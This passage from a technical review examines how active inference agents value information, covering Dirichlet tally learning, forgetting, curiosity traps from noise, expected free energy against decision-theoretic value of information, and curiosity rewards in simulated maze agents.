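Most active inference software for discrete states learns by tallying how often each observation has accompanied each hidden state. The tallies define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The estimated probability of an observation in a given state is its tally for that state divided by the state's total. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2025) set out the update rule in *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time*. Each observation adds one to the tallies, and an agent that is unsure which state it was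 in divides that one among the states according to its beliefs. They point out that the exact posterior is not a Dirichlet distribution when states are hidden, so the rule is an approximation. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) still uses the rule.

In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) compute novelty directly from the tallies. An observation with tally $a$, in a state whose tallies sum to $a_0$, has a novelty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1/a - 1/a_0)$ nats. For two possible outcomes, this averages to $1/(2a_0)$ nats, or $0.72/a_0$ bits, which declines in the same way as for the coin.

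The formula greatly overestimates the information to be gained when the tallies are small. In one simulation, a rat explored an 8×8 maze in which some squares gave a mild shock, and each tally started at 1/64. The novelty of an unvisited square was then 16 nats, although finding out whether a square gives a shock can provide at most 0.69 nats of information. A single visit reduced the novelty to 0.48 nats, below that limit. The rat had no preference for any location, and it visited nearly every square in 64 moves. Without the novelty term, it returned to its starting square after one move and stayed there.

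An option with random outcomes loses its appeal in the same way. In one of the 2019 simulations by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, a simulated rat chose 32 times between an arm with a small, certain reward and an arm with a large reward of unknown probability. When the true probability was 50%, the rat mostly chose the uncertain arm for the first ten trials and the safe one after that. Each outcome of the uncertain arm was still unpredictable, but the rat had learned the odds, so choosing that arm gave it little new information.

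Curiosity can also run out too soon. Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, simulated agents that repeatedly chose among 10 to 80 arms of a slot machine. One arm paid out 5 to 20 percentage points more often than the others, which all paid out half the time. The active inference agent chose the arm with the highest value of

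$$2\lambda\mu + \frac{1}{2\nu},$$

where $\mu$ is the estimated chance of a payout, $\nu$ is the arm's total tally and $\lambda$ is the strength of the preference for winning. With 1,000 simulated runs per setting, these agents at first lost less reward on average than two standard algorithms, Bayesian UCB and optimistic Thompson sampling. In the long run they lost more. With ten arms, their lead lasted for about 10,000 trials. Some of them had settled on a wrong arm and never left it.

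Suppose the best arm pays out 60% of the time, but after a run of bad luck the agent estimates 40%, while its estimate for another arm has settled at the true value of 50%. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the value used in these runs, the difference in estimated payouts is worth 0.02. The novelty of the unlucky arm falls below 0.02 once its tallies pass 25, and the agent never tries it again. Novelty shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but the likely error in an estimate shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the agent can stop trying an arm while its estimate is still badly wrong. Marković and colleagues attribute this to the fixed value of $\lambda$, but a simple schedule that lowered it over time did not solve the problem.

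### Forgetting

Tallies that only grow also make an agent slow to notice change. After 1,000 flips of a fair coin, one more flip moves the estimate by 0.0005, so if the coin is swapped for a biased one, the agent will need many flips to learn the new bias. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) warns that beliefs become entrenched in this way unless the designer adds a mechanism such as decay.

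Suppose the agent multiplies its tallies by 0.98 before adding each new flip. The total settles at 50, where the agent loses one flip's worth of data for each flip it sees. From then on, the agent expects to gain about $0.72/50 \approx 0.014$ bits from each flip. Over 10,000 flips of a fixed coin, it expects to gain about 144 bits, nearly all of which is information it had and discarded, compared with 6 bits for an agent that forgets nothing.

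A single coin will not hold a forgetful agent for long, because preferring something else by a little over 1% is enough to outweigh 0.014 bits. But the gain adds up over everything the agent tracks. If it keeps a separate, fading tally for each pixel of a 1,000-pixel screen of static, it gains about 14 bits from every look. It would then look away only if it preferred something else to any one picture by about 20,000 to 1. The static is a permanent curiosity trap, even though the agent's model correctly treats it as observation noise.

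When all tallies fade at every step, forgetting also makes neglected places novel again. If the agent ignores a second coin for 100 steps, that coin's total falls from 50 to 6.6. One flip of it is then worth 0.11 bits, more than seven times as much as a flip of the coin the agent has been watching. An agent with several such sources will therefore tend to keep switching between them.

An agent can learn from data that its forgetting is unnecessary, although data could not distinguish Model A from Model B for the television. When a coin's bias is fixed, an agent that forgets predicts the flips slightly worse than one that does not, by about 0.007 bits per flip. If the agent considers both a fixed and a changing bias, then after 5,000 flips the evidence favours a fixed bias by about 30 bits on average, or odds of a billion to one. An agent cannot make this comparison if its designer has built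 in the forgetting.

An agent may also forget even if no one designed it to. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, exact Bayesian updating never forgets, but that approximations such as variational inference lack this guarantee. Active inference normally uses variational inference. The tally rule is fairly safe from unintended forgetting, because without decay the totals can only rise.

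### Worlds that change

Forgetting makes sense when the world changes. In the other half of their study, Marković and colleagues let the best arm switch at random, with a probability between 0.5% and 4% per trial. After each outcome, the agent estimated the probability that a switch had just happened and moved all its tallies that fraction of the way back to their starting values. At a switching probability of 2%, the agent's memory of the arm in use covers roughly 50 trials, so that arm's novelty settles at about 0.014 bits, as it did for the forgetful coin-watcher. The novelty of a neglected arm rises back towards its starting value of 0.36 bits, which eventually makes the arm worth another try.

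When the best arm had a fixed advantage of 10 percentage points, the active inference agents lost less reward than both standard algorithms at every number of arms and every switching rate, though their lead shrank as the task got harder. In a variant that redrew all the payout probabilities after each switch, Bayesian UCB beat the agent that used the formula above when there were 10 arms and a 0.5% switching rate, the setting closest to an unchanging world.

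How an agent forgets also matters. In *Discrete state-space active inference in nonstationary environments*, Pancham (2021) had agents cross a small grid in runs of 128 trials, with a wind that turned 90 degrees every 16 trials. Moves with the wind always worked, moves against it failed half the time, and the wind blew agents sideways on half of their moves across it. A memory window that dropped all data older than a fixed number of trials significantly improved performance when the agent could reach the goal within one trial of four moves, and made no difference otherwise. A constant rate of decay made performance worse, as did a rule borrowed from LSTM networks, a type of neural network with a built-in memory. One difference is that the window kept the designer's starting tallies, whereas constant decay wore them away too. These agents ignored uncertainty about the effects of their moves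 when choosing a plan, so the experiment tested whether forgetting keeps a model accurate, not how it affects curiosity.

If the designer knows what can change, the agent can treat it as a hidden state and doesn't need to forget anything. It can also react sooner. *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019) describes a scheme in which an agent revises its beliefs about hidden states as new observations arrive, but updates its parameters only at the end of each sequence of observations. Schwartenbeck and colleagues gave their rat a cue that showed whether the uncertain arm was currently likely to give a reward. When the arm's chance of reward changed at random from trial to trial, the rat checked the cue first on nearly 100% of trials throughout the experiment. When it stayed the same, the rat stopped checking after about a third of the experiment.

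It is sensible for the rat to check the cue every time, since the result determines which arm it should choose. It is also sensible to keep retrying the arms of a slot machine whose payouts change. But neither information term depends on whether the thing that changes is useful to the agent. A coin whose bias drifts has the same novelty as an arm whose payouts drift, even if nothing depends on the coin, and the agent would return to it just as often if preferences did not affect its choices.

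### Models too rich to exhaust

Even in an unchanging world, an agent's model may give it so much to learn that in practice it never finishes. The screen with twenty black-or-white pixels can show about a million pictures. If the model has one bias per pixel, the agent gains 5.6 bits from the first look, but only 0.014 from the next look after 1,000. If the model instead keeps a separate count for each possible picture, with every count starting at one, the agent gains 0.61 bits from the first look and still gains about 0.32 from the next look after a million. The gain does run out eventually, but at one look per second it takes 12 days just to halve.

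An agent that looks for patterns over time can create the same problem with a single coin. If it thinks each flip might depend on the previous ten, it has 1,024 possible histories, each with its own bias to learn. The value of a flip then takes about 50,000 flips to fall to 0.014 bits, compared with 50 in the simple model. Each additional flip of history doubles the delay. An agent that also considers the simple model will find strong evidence for it much sooner, because the complicated model predicts badly when it has seen each history only a few times.

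The delay becomes permanent if the model keeps adding parameters. If the agent believes that the coin gets a new bias every day, it starts a fresh tally each morning. At 50 flips a day, it expects to gain about 2.3 bits of information every day, indefinitely. This is a trap if the coin never changes, but a good reason to keep looking at something that really is different each day, such as the news.

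### Noise that looks like structure

The entropy bound limits how much an agent can expect to learn according to its own model. If the model is wrong, the agent can keep expecting to learn long after it should have reached that limit.

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent is certain that it lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time and considers the two equally likely. The agent expects to learn 1 bit in total, including 0.19 bits from the first flip. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three and each tail divides them by three, so the agent's opinion wanders at random. The numbers of heads and tails will keep drawing level, and each time they do, the agent returns to even odds and again expects 0.19 bits from the next flip. Over 10,000 flips, its expected gains add up to about 56 bits on average, and this total grows with the square root of the number of flips. The agent spends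 longer and longer periods confident of one wrong answer or the other, so its bursts of curiosity get rarer but never stop.

This depends on the two hypotheses being equally wrong. If the coin landed heads 55% of the time, the agent would eventually settle on 75% and lose interest. Many wrong models leave the agent mistaken and no longer curious in this way. But hypotheses are more likely to be equally wrong about pure noise than about most other things. An agent that is sure the television's pictures follow some hidden order will find many possible orders equally bad at predicting the next picture.

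The remedy is to include noise among the hypotheses. If the agent had also allowed that the coin might be fair, the evidence for fairness would have averaged about 15 bits after 100 flips, leaving almost nothing to learn.

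## How much weight information gets against goals

A source of information can trap an agent only if the agent will give up something it wants in order to keep looking. How much it will give up depends on how heavily it weighs information against its preferences. Expected free energy counts one nat of expected information as much as one nat of preference, whatever the information is for. An older measure from decision theory values information by how much it improves a choice. The difference between the two values is the part of the agent's curiosity that does not serve its goals.

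### Information as a means and as an end

In the 1960s the decision analyst Ronald Howard defined the value of information as the reward a decision maker would give up to resolve an uncertainty before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives the usual measure for a risk-neutral decision maker, which is the expected monetary benefit of learning the answer first. By this definition, information that cannot change the choice has no value.

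Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diseases, each with its own treatment. The right treatment is worth +1 and the wrong one −1. The doctor treats once and never learns the outcome. Without a test, the expected result is 0. A test that is right 70% of the time raises it to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the test is worth 0.4. Now suppose the doctor is already 90% sure of the diagnosis. Even if another such test contradicts it, the doctor is still 79% sure and gives the same treatment, so that test is worth nothing.

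A doctor who minimises expected free energy adds the information gain to this value, if the utilities are in nats and the doctor takes the test result into account when planning.

| Test | Value for the choice | Information gain | Most this doctor would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, at 50% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| One more test, at 90% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The excess is small here, but it exists even when the test is useless. Friston and colleagues present this as a feature of expected free energy, which makes an agent seek information "beyond what is necessary for solving a particular task".

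Papers on active inference sometimes suggest that an agent without the bonus would not seek information at all. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) describes three simulated mice in a T-maze, each with two moves per trial. Cheese lay in the left or right upper arm, a cue in the lower arm showed which, and a mouse that entered an upper arm could not leave. The mouse that minimised expected free energy read the cue and then fetched the cheese. The mouse that maximised information gain read the cue but never went for the cheese. The mouse that maximised expected utility was indifferent between reading the cue and waiting in the centre, which the paper calls suboptimal.

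That mouse failed because it scored only fixed sequences of moves, such as "cue, then left", each with an even chance of ending in the wrong arm. The correct arm had a utility of 6, the wrong one −6, and the arms paid out as expected 98% of the time. Every fixed sequence has an expected utility of 0, while the plan "read the cue, then go where it points" has an expected utility of 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76. A planner that can consider such conditional plans values the cue at 5.76 nats for the cheese alone, more than eight times the 0.69 nats of information the cue offers. Friston and colleagues use the same kind of maze to argue that Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to visit the cue, but their argument also leaves out conditional plans.

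### Expected free energy as a reward on beliefs

Wei compares the two kinds of agent in a common framework. The standard way to plan under uncertainty is to treat the agent's belief $b$ as the state of the problem, so that actions move the agent from one belief to another and each step brings a reward. Wei shows that expected free energy fits this format, with the reward

$$R(b,a) = E[\ln C(o)] + IG(b,a),$$

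where $IG(b,a)$ is the expected information gain from taking action $a$ with belief $b$. Two things differ from the standard problem. The reward contains an information term, and the planned beliefs are open-loop, so they leave out what the agent would learn along the way.

For a fixed action, ordinary expected reward is linear in the agent's belief. If a rat is 70% sure that the food is on the left, going left is worth 70% of what it would be worth if the rat were certain. A better-informed agent can choose better actions, so the value of acting optimally is convex in the belief. Learning where the food is therefore never lowers an optimal agent's expected reward, as long as the act of finding out doesn't itself reduce the reward.

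Wei proves that the reward from expected free energy is concave in the agent's belief. If a sign shows exactly where the food is, reading it gives 0.69 nats of information to a rat that has no idea where to look, 0.33 nats to a rat that is 90% sure, and none to a rat that already knows. The information term rewards the agent for becoming certain, so the reward is largest when the agent starts out ignorant. An uncertain belief can therefore score better than a certain one, and Wei warns that the agent may be "distracted" from its task.

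Suppose the maze has a lever that hides the food again at random and then lights up the new location. A rat that already knows where the food is gains nothing useful by pulling the lever, but each pull earns it 0.69 nats by making it uncertain and then informing it.

Wei also describes the objective used in active sensing, where a designer rewards the agent for low uncertainty after an observation, regardless of how uncertain it was before. The rat at the lever has no uncertainty after each pull, but it would also have none if it left the lever alone, so pulling brings no extra reward. The active sensing reward is convex in the belief, and Wei expects it to distract agents less.

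### What the bonus makes up for

If optimal planning already values information, the bonus needs another justification. Wei argues that it partly makes up for the limits of open-loop planning. Wei compares three agents that all update their beliefs when observations arrive. The first plans optimally. The second maximises reward but plans as if it would never observe anything again. The third plans the same way as the second but has the information bonus.

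Blind planning costs most where observations would tell the agent most. Wei shows that the advantage of being able to react to the next observation is at most

$$\frac{R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\,IG(b,a)},$$

where $R_{max}$ is the size of the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent cares about later steps. If an observation carries no information, being able to react to it is worth nothing. A bonus that grows with information gain therefore pushes the blind planner towards the observations whose usefulness it fails to foresee.

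The main theorem bounds each blind planner's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the optimal one:

$$\text{without bonus:}\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon + (C+1)\,\epsilon_{IG}\cdot\frac{\gamma R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

$$\text{with bonus:}\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon + (C+1)\,\epsilon_{IG}\left(\frac{\gamma R_{max}}{1-\gamma} - 1\right)\right].$$

Here $\epsilon_{IG}$ is the average information gain per step under optimal behaviour, $\epsilon$ measures how poorly the blind planner rates the optimal planner's actions, and $C$ limits how differently the agents spend their time. The −1 in the second bound comes from the bonus.

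The bonus reduces the information part of the regret bound only modestly, by a fraction $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma R_{max})$. With a largest reward of about 2 nats, that is about 6% at a discount factor of 0.9 and half of 1% at 0.99, so the reduction is smallest when the agent plans furthest ahead. Both expressions are upper bounds, so a smaller one does not prove that the regret itself is lower.

The theorem needs three assumptions. The first is that the designer has set the preferences strongly enough that, along the optimal path, each observation raises the expected reward by at least as much as it reduces the information left to gain. An observation can raise the expected reward only by letting the agent act differently, so this assumption in effect requires the information to be useful. The second is that the agent with the bonus resembles the optimal planner at least as closely as the agent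 without it does, as measured by $\epsilon$. Wei finds this plausible because the bonus encourages looking, but it assumes part of what one would want to prove.

The last assumption is that every agent gains at least 2 nats of information at every step. A yes-or-no question can yield at most 0.69 nats, so the rat's sign does not qualify. Nor does any finite set of fixed facts, because an agent that kept gaining 2 nats per step would eventually learn them all. The assumption holds only in a world that keeps producing new information. One example is the television with eight random pictures, which yields 2.08 nats per look if the agent treats each picture as a hidden state. Wei calls the assumption conservative and adds that all three agents soon behave alike in milder environments. But the theorem then covers the bonus only in worlds where a curiosity trap is possible, and the assumption about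 preferences has to rule the trap out.

### Counting one fact five times

Open-loop planning also makes the agent miscount the information itself. Suppose a cue reveals a fixed yes-or-no fact exactly, and the agent considers a plan to stay at the cue for five steps. Millidge and colleagues describe the standard practice, which is to score each time step separately and add up the scores. At every step of the open-loop plan, the fact still looks like an even bet:

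$$\sum_{t=1}^{5} I(s;o_t) = 5 \times (1 - 0) = 5 \text{ bits}.$$

The true figure for all five observations together is

$$I(s;o_{1:5}) = H[s] - H[s\,|\,o_{1:5}] = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

Expected information gain does not require the first calculation. Van Oostrum and colleagues write the epistemic term as a single divergence over the whole sequence of future states, given the whole sequence of observations, so a fixed fact counts once.

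Counting repeated readings separately overstates the information most when the cue is most reliable. One reading of a cue that is right three times out of four gives 0.19 bits. Five readings give 0.94 bits when counted separately and 0.61 when counted together, so the separate count is about 50% too high. With a perfect cue, the separate count is five times the combined count.

Replanning usually corrects the mistake, but it comes too late if the first step is hard to undo. Suppose the cue is behind a one-way door, and each of the five steps behind it has 0.5 bits less pragmatic value than staying outside. By going through, the agent gains 1 bit of information and loses 2.5 bits of pragmatic value. The agent still goes through because the information gain in its open-loop plan adds up to 5 bits.

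The miscount also hides differences between sources. Five reports on unrelated yes-or-no questions offer 5 bits to an agent that reads one per step. The open-loop score is the same for these reports as for a single cue that the agent rereads five times.

### Sophisticated inference

Friston and colleagues introduced sophisticated inference so that the agent plans with the beliefs it would have after each possible observation. For each action, the agent lists the likely observations, works out how each would change its belief, and scores the next action under the new belief. An action's score is its immediate expected free energy plus the average score of what would follow. This is a tree search, and the agent drops branches with a probability below a threshold (1/16 in the simulations) to save computation.

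The first reading at the cue settles the agent's belief in every branch. Later readings add no information, so the five-step plan scores 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1 bit.

Looking ahead in this way also lets the agent consider how it will use the information. In one simulation, Friston and colleagues gave a rat 32 trials in a T-maze with a cue, and after the first couple of trials the reward was always on the left. A rat that looked two moves ahead kept visiting the cue until trial 16, while a rat that looked only one move ahead stopped at trial 10. When the cue was mildly unpleasant, the rat that looked two moves ahead still used it until trial 12, but the other rat stayed in the centre and learned nothing.

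But an agent that plans in this way no longer needs the information bonus to correct its plans. Its preferences and correct forecasts of its beliefs already give the optimal plan, as they did for the mouse that valued the cue at 5.76. Wei makes this point about sophisticated inference, which would match the Bayes-optimal planner exactly without the information term. With the term, the agent counts information twice, once for the better choices it allows and again for its own sake, like the doctor who would give up 0.48 for a test worth 0.40.

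In some tasks the second bonus for information roughly cancels out between the options. If a mouse that guesses an arm learns from the result where the cheese was, it gains almost as much information by guessing as by reading the cue, so the bonus hardly favours either. The second bonus affects behaviour when the agent could reach its goal without the information, or when the information has nothing to do with the goal.

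Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, seem to find that the information drive is necessary. In their Reactivity Maze, the goal is at one of two places on a ring, and a cue shows which. Reaching the goal scores 1, going to the wrong place scores −1, and taking a safe exit scores 0.33. After visiting the cue, the agent lands at a random place on the ring and has to choose its next move accordingly. Agents without the information drive did not seek the cue, even though their future moves could depend on their location. An agent that had the drive but whose future moves could not depend on its location was unable to use the cue's information. Only agents with both the drive and location-dependent moves solved the maze reliably.

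A correct reward maximiser would visit this cue, though, because knowing the goal's location raises the best available reward from 0.33 to 1. These agents did not, probably because of a flaw in how they represent plans. Nuijten and de Vries let each planned action depend on the goal's true location as well as the agent's own. They meant this to represent what the agent would do after reading the cue, but the formula allows it even when the plan doesn't include a visit to the cue. An agent can therefore plan to "walk to the goal" without planning to find out where the goal is, so visiting the cue appears to have no benefit.

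Wei describes the same error in an older planning method called QMDP, though it comes from the opposite assumption. QMDP assumes that the agent will see the hidden state at the next step, while open-loop planning assumes that it will never learn anything. Both methods therefore give no value to gathering information, and the bonus helps correct this. How much information an agent should seek for its own sake thus depends partly on how poorly it plans.

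### Setting the exchange rate

The designer controls the weight of the bonus through the strength of the preferences. Wei sets the preference for an outcome proportional to $\exp(\lambda r(o))$, where $r(o)$ is its reward. Up to a constant factor, the agent then maximises

$$r + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,IG.$$

Wei calls $\lambda$ a temperature, but it acts as an inverse temperature, because a larger $\lambda$ makes the preferences sharper. At $\lambda = 10$, the doctor would pay 0.41 for the first test and 0.003 for the useless one. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the doctor would pay 1.22 for the first test, three times what it is worth, and 0.30 for the useless one. The warning about distraction applies to agents with a small $\lambda$, whose preferences are weak compared with the information available.

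In the limit of large $\lambda$, only reward matters, so the agent's performance depends on how well it plans. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) recounts a proof from 2023 that, in this limit, the standard form of expected free energy is optimal for one-step problems but not in general for longer ones. Sophisticated inference is optimal for any finite number of steps.

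Papers disagree about whether the weight is a free choice. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, argue that active inference "removes this tuning entirely", because the derivation puts preferences and information in the same unit and so fixes the weight at 1. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* holds that the core theory leaves the exchange rate between the two unspecified. The second view is closer to how designers use the formula, since the weight is fixed at 1 only after someone has decided how many nats a reward is worth. Cooper and Velasquez, for example, put task rewards directly into the score, so multiplying every reward by ten would cut the weight of information relative to the agent's goals to a tenth.

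With the rewards as given, a weight of 1 on information did fairly well. Cooper and Velasquez tested tasks in which an agent incurs a penalty for making observations and then commits to an answer. Across the weights they tried in five of these tasks, a weight of 1 earned the most reward in two and 0.5 earned the most in three. The information bonus helped most when the agent had many observations to choose from and the task had many possible states. On one grid task with 64 squares, the agent succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a comparison planner.

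It also bought too much information when the penalty for a wrong answer was no larger than the reward for a right one. In the doctor's case, for example, a first test priced at 0.45 is worth 0.05 less than its price but offers 0.082 nats of information. The doctor will buy it at any weight above 0.05/0.082, or about 0.61, and so overpays at a weight of 1. When the penalty for a mistake is very large, almost any test is worth its price, so the weight hardly matters.

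In *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026), the designer specifies an amount of information instead of a weight. The agent must choose plans whose expected information is at least as large as the entropy of its goals, so an agent with vaguer goals has to learn more. The weight is then the multiplier on this constraint, which measures how strongly the requirement affects the plan. If the agent would meet the requirement anyway, the multiplier is zero and there is no extra curiosity. As the requirement rises, the multiplier grows and eventually levels off, and at one value the solution matches that of expected free energy.

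A constant weight has another defect when the agent is learning how its world works, because novelty fades faster than the likely error in an estimate ($1/N$ against $1/\sqrt{N}$). After 10,000 trials, $1/N$ is a hundred times smaller than $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a weight that suited the start is far too small. This is how some of the slot-machine agents of Marković and colleagues came to give up on the best arm. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* proves that, for any weight that does not grow with the number of episodes, there are problems in which the agent has a fixed chance of abandoning the best action for good, and its regret then grows in proportion to time. Using the square root of the novelty, suitably scaled, reduces the regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, but this guarantee is no better than that of methods that simply count visits.

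The same agent can also be too curious. When it has to learn which observations belong to which state, it may prefer a worse action because that action produces many distinct observations. With a constant weight on information, the agent can therefore explore too little of what matters to its goal and too much of everything else.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* makes its strongest case for valuing information apart from present goals when those goals change. If an opponent picks each new goal after seeing what the agent has learned, an agent that explored only for its earlier goals can have regret that grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes. An agent using the corrected information bonus, which does not depend on any goal, still has regret that grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. This result also covers agents that set their own goals from their experience, for which knowledge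 with no present use protects against doing badly on later goals. When the goal is fixed, the bonus has no such advantage.

### Sufficient curiosity

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, ask how large the weight must be for an agent both to learn the truth and to perform well. They use a decision rule from *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026), an earlier paper by the same authors, in which the designer chooses the unknown quantity $s$ that is worth learning about. At each step the agent picks the query $x$ with the highest value of

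$$\beta_t\, I(s;(x,y)) - E[h_t(y)].$$

Here $y$ is the result of the query, $h_t(y) \ge 0$ is a penalty that estimates how far the result falls short of the best possible one, and $\beta_t$ is the curiosity coefficient. The coefficient corresponds to $1/\lambda$, so a higher value makes the agent more curious.

Curiosity is sufficient when

$$\beta_t \ge \min_x \frac{E[h_t(y)]}{I(s;(x,y))}.$$

Suppose one query has an expected penalty of 0.2 and offers 0.05 nats, while another has a penalty of 1 and offers 0.5 nats. The ratios of penalty to information are 4 and 2, so $\beta$ must be at least 2 for either query to be worth its penalty. The agent picks the query with the best score, so at that level it picks one that is worth its penalty.

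The agent gains at least $1/\beta$ nats of information about $s$ for every unit of expected penalty it incurs. It cannot learn more about $s$ than its initial uncertainty $H_0$, so its total expected penalty is at most $\beta H_0$.

Li and colleagues need two more conditions to conclude that the agent learns the truth. The initial uncertainty $H_0$ must be finite, and the wrong hypotheses must, on average, predict a penalty at least $A$ higher than the true one does, for some positive $A$. The average probability that the agent gives to wrong hypotheses over $T$ queries is then at most $\beta H_0/(AT)$. With 64 equally likely hypotheses, $\beta = 2$ and $A = 0.5$, this bound falls below 5% after about 333 queries. Li and colleagues state the theorem for the final query, but the proof bounds only the average over time. Because of the condition on $A$, the agent may never distinguish two hypotheses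 that predict the same penalties, and the guarantee fails if the true hypothesis predicts higher penalties than the alternatives.

The theorem on performance covers an unknown smooth function that the agent models with a Gaussian process, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a curve. With high probability, the total regret is at most

$$\bar\beta_T\,\rho_T + L\left(\sqrt{\zeta_T} + \sqrt{2/\pi}\right)\sqrt{C\,T\rho_T} + \sum_t B_t.$$

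The first term is the regret due to curiosity, where $\bar\beta_T$ is the largest coefficient used and $\rho_T$ is the most information that $T$ queries could reveal. The second is the regret due to uncertainty about the function, where $L$ measures how sharply regret changes with the result, $\zeta_T$ grows slowly with the number of queries, and $C$ depends on the measurement noise. The last term sums the errors $B_t$ in the agent's estimate of its own regret, which no amount of curiosity removes.

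The condition becomes harder to meet as the agent learns, because the information gain in the denominator shrinks. If every query carries an expected penalty of at least $m$, the budget argument implies that $\beta$ must reach at least $Tm/H_0$ at some point during $T$ queries. With $\beta$ this large, the first theorem's bound on the average error never falls below $m/A$. One experiment by Li and colleagues penalises the distance between a noisy measurement and the best possible value. With noise of 0.05, the expected penalty is at least 0.04 even at the best point, so the first term of the regret bound grows by at least 0.04 per query. The bound therefore does not establish "no-regret", which means that average regret goes to zero. Li and colleagues also advise lowering $\beta$ over time to improve performance, but their condition may require raising it.

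In experiments on a small problem with six hypotheses and four actions, only one of which was informative, Li and colleagues tried curiosity coefficients of 2, 0.8 and 0.05, and concluded that the agent learned consistently only with enough curiosity. In a search for the highest point of a curve, they tried values from 0.3 to 6. Once curiosity was sufficient, smaller coefficients gave less regret, and larger ones made the agent query for information it did not need.

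In simulations of a chemical plume, too large a coefficient even made the agent's estimates worse. The agent had to find a source, estimate the wind, or work out which of six sources were active, without overloading its sensor. It needed a larger coefficient when its measurements revealed less about the unknown quantity. Li and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value, raising it only while the information term stays small, and stopping when the estimates no longer improve.

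All these guarantees concern an unknown that stays fixed. Li and colleagues list changing environments, hidden states and wrong models among the cases where their results can degrade, and the hidden state in Cooper and Velasquez's tasks never changes. In the budget argument, a changing unknown can remove the limit on total information. If the agent counts each new picture on the random television as something to learn, it gains 2.08 nats per look, however many times it looks. It can then accept an expected penalty of up to $2.08\beta$ at every look, indefinitely, while still meeting the condition for sufficient curiosity.

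## Experiments near sources of noise

The agents in the examples so far could calculate their information gain because they had few hidden states and few possible observations. An agent with a camera cannot, because to find the expected information gain of one action, it would have to go through every possible next image, work out how each would change its beliefs, and average the results. Even at 8×8 pixels in 256 shades of grey, there are about $10^{154}$ possible images. If the agent is also learning the weights of a neural network, exact Bayesian updating is infeasible as well.

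Designers of large agents reward a proxy that is easier to measure than information gain, and hope that the two rise and fall together. Noise can trap such an agent even where the true information gain is zero, because the agent responds only to the proxy.

### What noise does to the stand-ins

Suppose an agent watches a number that varies at random around a fixed average, with a variance of 1. It uses the average of the $n$ readings it has seen to predict the next one, so its expected squared error is $1 + 1/n$. The 1 is irreducible noise, and the $1/n$ comes from the agent's imperfect estimate of the true average.

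An agent rewarded for prediction error is paid for both parts, so its reward never falls below 1. Three other stand-ins try to isolate the part that the agent can reduce:

- **Disagreement.** The designer trains several models on different samples of data and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. If each model has its own $n$ readings, their predictions differ with a variance of $1/n$.
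- **Error minus predicted noise.** The agent also learns to predict how noisy each reading will be, and subtracts this from its error. If it predicts the noise correctly, $1/n$ is left.
- **Learning progress.** The agent is rewarded for the drop in its error after an update. One more reading lowers the expected error by $1/n - 1/(n+1)$.

The true information gain about the average is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+1/n)$ nats.

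| Readings so far | Prediction error | Disagreement, or error minus noise | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

Only a reward based on prediction error persists as an agent keeps observing noise. Information gain and learning progress both fade, learning progress faster. Ten times as much data cuts information gain to about a tenth and learning progress to about a hundredth.

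Another stand-in is the change in a learned latent state, the compressed summary that a neural network uses in place of a hidden state. The network predicts its latent state before each observation and revises it afterwards, and the agent's reward is the size of the revision. With exact inference, this reward would average out to the state information gain. Noise gives the agent no reward if the network has learned to leave it out of the latent state, but gives an endless reward if the network has learned to encode it.

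### Mazes with flickering walls

In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) ran the most direct test of a curiosity reward derived from free energy. They simulated an agent with a duck's body in a series of mazes. At each step it received an 8×8 image showing colours and distances, sensed its own speed, and chose how far to turn and how fast to move. It lost 1 point for hitting a wall and 1 point for failing to leave the maze within 30 steps.

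The agent's curiosity reward was the change in its latent state,

$$D_{KL}[q(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)],$$

where $p(z_t)$ is the network's prediction of the latent state and $q(z_t)$ is its revised estimate after it receives the image. The same divergence is the complexity term in the network's own training, so the network learns to make it small while the agent learns to seek out places where it is large. This is the right way round, unlike the epistemic term of Champion and colleagues' dSprites agent, which favoured small changes. An earlier method measured the change in the network's weights instead. It was expensive, and it gave a single value for a whole batch of experience, so it could not identify which observations had been informative.

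Tinker and colleagues compared six types of agent. One had only the points in the maze as a reward. Another also had an entropy reward for varying its actions. Two had a curiosity reward, based either on prediction error or on the change in latent state, and the last two each combined the entropy reward with one of these curiosity rewards. They trained 360 agents of each type, both with ordinary walls and with some walls near the wrong exits changing colour at random at every step.

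In the first experiment, a nearby exit always gave 1 point, while a more distant exit behind an obstacle gave 0 or 10 points with equal probability, an average of 5. The agents trained for 500 episodes. In the second experiment, agents moved through three mazes of increasing size, for 500, 2,000 and 4,000 episodes. The correct exit gave 10 points and every other exit deducted half a point. The correct exit changed sides from one maze to the next, so the agents had to unlearn a habit.

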